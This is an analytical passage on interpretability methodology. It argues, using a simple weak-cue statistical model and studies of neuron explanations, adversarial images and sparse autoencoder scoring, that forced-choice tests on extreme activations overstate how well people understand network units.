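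This check is weaker than it sounds. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two networks in the harder test. A separate cluster could also be too small to see, since each ImageNet category makes up only about 0.1% of the photographs. A single peak shows only that the activations vary smoothly, and the content of the photographs can still change completely as activation falls from its maximum.

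### How much a weak cue can achieve

A simplified model illustrates how little a person needs to know to do well on the easy version. The model was not part of the study.

Let a be a unit's activation for a photograph, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that activations follow a normal distribution. The viewer can't see a. She sees a cue c, such as how furry the photograph looks, which is related to the activation by

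c = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) · e.

Here e is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the cue and the activation. She always picks the query photograph with the higher cue. If the two photographs have activations a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the higher, the probability that she is right is

Φ( ρ(a₁ − a₂) / √(2(1 − ρ²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% at 0 and about 84% at 1.

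If ρ = 0.2, the cue accounts for only 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. With query photographs 4 standard deviations above and below the mean, the value in the brackets is 0.2 × 8 / 1.386, or about 1.15, so she is right 88% of the time.

| Strongly activating query | Accuracy if the other query is equally far below the mean | Accuracy if the other query stays 4 standard deviations below |
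|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations above the mean | 88% | 88% |
| 99th percentile | 75% | 82% |
| 95th percentile | 68% | 79% |
| 85th percentile | 62% | 77% |

If someone picked both photographs at random, she would be right only 56% of the time.

The two columns differ a lot, so it matters how the study chose its weakly activating queries. Zimmermann and colleagues give percentiles only for the strongly activating ones, but they write that they selected the weakly activating images "analogously", and their activation plots mark the 5th and 15th percentiles as well as the 95th and 85th. So both queries almost certainly moved towards the middle, which makes the first column the right comparison.

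In the model, a viewer needs a correlation of only about 0.15 to score 80% on the extreme photographs. The same viewer would score 69% at the 99th percentile, 64% at the 95th and 59% at the 85th. Someone who scored 65% on the extremes, as crowdworkers did with synthetic images in 2021, would score 59% at the 99th percentile, which is close enough to chance to fit what Zimmermann and colleagues describe.

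The model also casts doubt on their interpretation of the drop. They present the 99th percentile as a very small increase in difficulty and find it striking that people did so much worse. But about 12,800 ImageNet photographs lie above the 99th percentile, while the easy queries came from the top 200. In the model, moving from the easy queries to the 99th percentile shrinks the gap between the two activations by more than 40%, and accuracy falls by 13 points even though the viewer reads the cue equally well throughout. We should therefore expect a sharp drop from someone with a weak but steady grasp of the unit, and the drop doesn't show that people understand the unit only at its extremes.

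But her understanding might stop there. A unit could respond clearly to skis in the top 0.1% of photographs and to nothing recognizable below that. A viewer who looked for skis would be right almost every time on the extremes but have to guess on photographs at the 99th percentile. Real activations can also have longer tails than a normal distribution, which would make the first step harder than it is in the model. Average scores at a few levels of difficulty can't easily distinguish these possibilities.

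Scores for individual units don't settle the question either. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the drop in a unit's score was not strongly correlated with its score on the easy task, and that units that were easy to predict at the extremes weren't always easy to predict at less extreme activations. These findings aren't strong evidence that such units behave differently further down, because the weak-cue model doesn't predict a simple relationship between the easy score and the drop. In that model, at the 99th percentile, a score of 65% falls by 6 points, a score of 88% by 13 and a score of 99% by 8.

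### What the extremes leave out

A unit also affects the network's output on ordinary photographs, and there are far more of those. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the photographs that activate it most. They set the activation of each channel in a ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time, and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of the changes.

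| Photographs that activate the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Someone who perfectly understood a channel's response to its top 100 photographs would understand less than 2% of what the channel does in the network. Each of the top 15 photographs, though, had nearly nine times the effect of an average one. The top 10% accounted for 39% of the effect in later layers, compared with 12% in the first layer.

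The rest of a unit's activation range matters because the images there often show something different from those at the top. Channel 136 in the last stage of the network responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A viewer who had learned "snow" from a visualization would do very well on the most strongly activating photographs, but if a harder query showed a dog on a lawn, she would have no reason to choose it. Even a varied set of visualizations might not expose this kind of polysemantic unit, because each visualization is optimized for high activation.

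Results from Oikarinen and Weng also allow a rough check of the correlation assumed in the weak-cue model. They took short verbal descriptions of the channels in the network's last stage, used a separate model to estimate how well each photograph fitted the description, and compared these estimates with the real activations. The average correlations were 0.09, 0.12 and 0.19 for three existing description methods. Their own method, which combines several weighted concepts, reached 0.29 or 0.38, depending on where the concepts came from. In the weak-cue model, correlations from 0.09 to 0.38 would give scores from about 70% to 99% on the extreme photographs. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore realistic, although a person looking at a picture may notice things that no short description captures.

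A stricter test replaced a channel's real activations with those its description predicted. On a scale where always predicting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the existing methods for describing channels reached about 0.02 at most, and the new one reached 0.07. Descriptions that fit the photographs that activate a channel most strongly may still be nearly useless as a substitute for the channel.

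Studies that ask people to rate descriptions often have the same limitation. Raters usually see only the most activating images and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this tests whether the images that activate a unit match the description, but not whether images that match the description activate the unit. The butterfly unit in AlexNet easily passed the first test but failed the second.

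Tests usually rely on extreme images partly because testing the whole range with people is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label every image in the dataset for one description of one unit would cost about $600. Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images. If a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, that error rate produces about 130 false sightings for each real one. The researchers cut the cost roughly 150-fold by showing people the most informative images more often and combining their answers statistically, which makes testing the whole range affordable.

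The top examples can also depend on which text someone searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text and found the ten sentences in each that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have formed a convincing but misleading account of the neuron.

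Researchers examined 25 neurons in BERT by collecting sets of sentences that activated each one most. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed between collections of text, with an average of 2.5 different ones per neuron. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did. The researchers attribute this partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together, so that the sentences furthest in almost any direction will have something in common.

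A forced-choice test wouldn't detect this problem if the reference and query examples came from the same collection. For example, a person who thought neuron 221 was about songs would get the Quora questions right. The image experiments with natural exemplars have the same weakness, because both their reference and query photographs came from ImageNet. Synthetic reference images don't come from a collection, but the query photographs used with them do. BERT is a language model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in image classifiers.

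### It depends on the wrong answers

Psychologists have had a closely related argument about whether people can predict how networks label meaningless images. These images look like abstract art or television static, but a network confidently classifies them as objects such as a bagel or a baseball.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the labels a neural network had given to adversarial images. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 images and chose between the network's label for each one and a label from one of the other images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone worried that people might be relying on superficial resemblances, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a yellowish blob. So they also had people choose between the network's first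 and second choices, and among all 48 labels. Most participants still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how networks classify images, though they doubted that people could name the objects without a list of options.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected first to how Zhou and Firestone had reported it. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on only two images counted as better than chance. Even blindfolded participants would appear to show 45% agreement by this method. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images. When participants chose between the network's first and second choices, average agreement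 was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their own first experiment changed only the wrong answers. They took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were picked at random from the original list, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the image, that fell to 28.5%. For example, the network classified one image with a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People could see that the image suggested something orange and glowing, but that didn't tell them which label the network had chosen.

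The forced-choice test for units may also overstate understanding. A photograph from the opposite end of a unit's range is like a random wrong label, because it probably has nothing in common with the reference images. A harder test would pair a photograph that strongly activates the unit with one that looks like the visualization but hardly activates it. People might do far worse on such pairs. However, Dujmović and colleagues chose their labels to tempt people, so the 28.5% measures performance on hard choices, not typical ones. Similarly, a low score on deliberately confusing photographs wouldn't show that a visualization is useless for everyday questions.

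Dujmović and colleagues also made new images by starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them until a network confidently assigned them a chosen label. Participants saw three of these images at a time and were asked to pick the one that matched the label. They did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single image. This procedure is very similar to activation maximization without the penalties and transformations that make visualizations readable. The result supports the idea that people need those additions, even when a network classifies the image confidently without them.

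The two sides disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. Both accept that people do better than chance on many of these images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), that even subtle changes meant to mislead networks influence people, so people and networks do seem to respond to some of the same things. How large this overlap appears depends on which answers people are given to choose from.

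### Shortcuts in automated scores

Automated tests can also overstate understanding, and several studies from 2026 show how. Most of these studies examine the scores that language models give to explanations of sparse autoencoder features. Besides the rule that counted marked tokens, Chen tested one that checked only whether the middle token was marked. This second rule was right 98% of the time on the same collection of test results. The collection's builders had centred most of its text snippets on the token where the feature was most active, so the position of the marked token revealed the answer.

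In a different test, Chen trained a small model to predict activations in these snippets without any explanations. It reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations. This is similar to asking people to choose between two covered photographs without any reference images. A high score in either test may reflect how the researchers built the questions.

Explanations still help when the shortcuts are gone. Chen cut new stretches of text at random positions and gave one scorer either the real explanations or shuffled ones that belonged to other features. The average correlation between its predictions and the activations was 0.33 with the real explanations and 0.01 with the shuffled ones. Chen concludes that the level of a score on the older data reveals little about an explanation, but he found no evidence that published rankings of features were wrong. He recommends that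 researchers report, alongside every score, how well the best rule does without the explanation.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the settings of the scoring procedure affect scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts frozen at random values. The frozen versions scored nearly as well, much as random networks had in some earlier tests. So a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, even if the explanations predict when its features are active.

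Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe how a test can fail to detect a polysemantic feature. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so it can't show that an explanation mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. They also found that the features that contribute most to a model's activity tend to be harder to interpret, so an average that counts every feature equally makes the model look easier to understand than it is.

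*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* leaves out the written explanation, so a badly worded one can't make a clear feature look obscure. The forced-choice task with images also has this advantage, because participants see the reference images, but it still depends on which images the researchers choose.

### In defence of the easy test

Researchers who look at a unit often want to know what activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues defend their task by arguing that it closely resembles how people use these methods in practice. Someone debugging a classifier may notice that one unit was unusually active when the network made a mistake, and ask what it was responding to. The top of the unit's activation range is the right part to study for this purpose, and the large effect of each top photograph in Oikarinen and Weng's data supports that choice.

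The defence is weaker when someone starts from an image and wants to predict how a unit will respond. Suppose a viewer in the weak-cue model finds a photograph that fits the visualization extremely well, with a cue 4 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of 0.2, the unit's expected activation is only 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the photograph has about a 6% chance of being in the unit's top 1%. Yet the same viewer would score 88% on the forced-choice test. An auditor who screened photographs by their resemblance to the visualization would raise many false alarms and miss most of the photographs that activate the unit strongly.

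Even an easy test can't produce a good score without some real information. In the model, a correlation of zero gives 50% at every level of difficulty. Extreme photographs make a weak relationship easy to detect, as a large sample does in statistics, but they can't create one.

Easy questions also can't explain why some kinds of reference image work better than others. People who saw natural exemplars and people who saw synthetic images answered equally easy questions, yet natural exemplars helped more for every network tested with both. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had an advantage over the ordinary one when the photographs were equally extreme.

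Because the questions are easy, the other explanations have less to account for. If people understood each unit in detail, we would need to explain why their expectations match the functions that networks learn so closely. But a correlation of about 0.15 is enough for a score of 80%, and a loose match could produce that correlation. A unit only has to respond a little more, on average, to photographs that share some colour, texture or object with its visualization.
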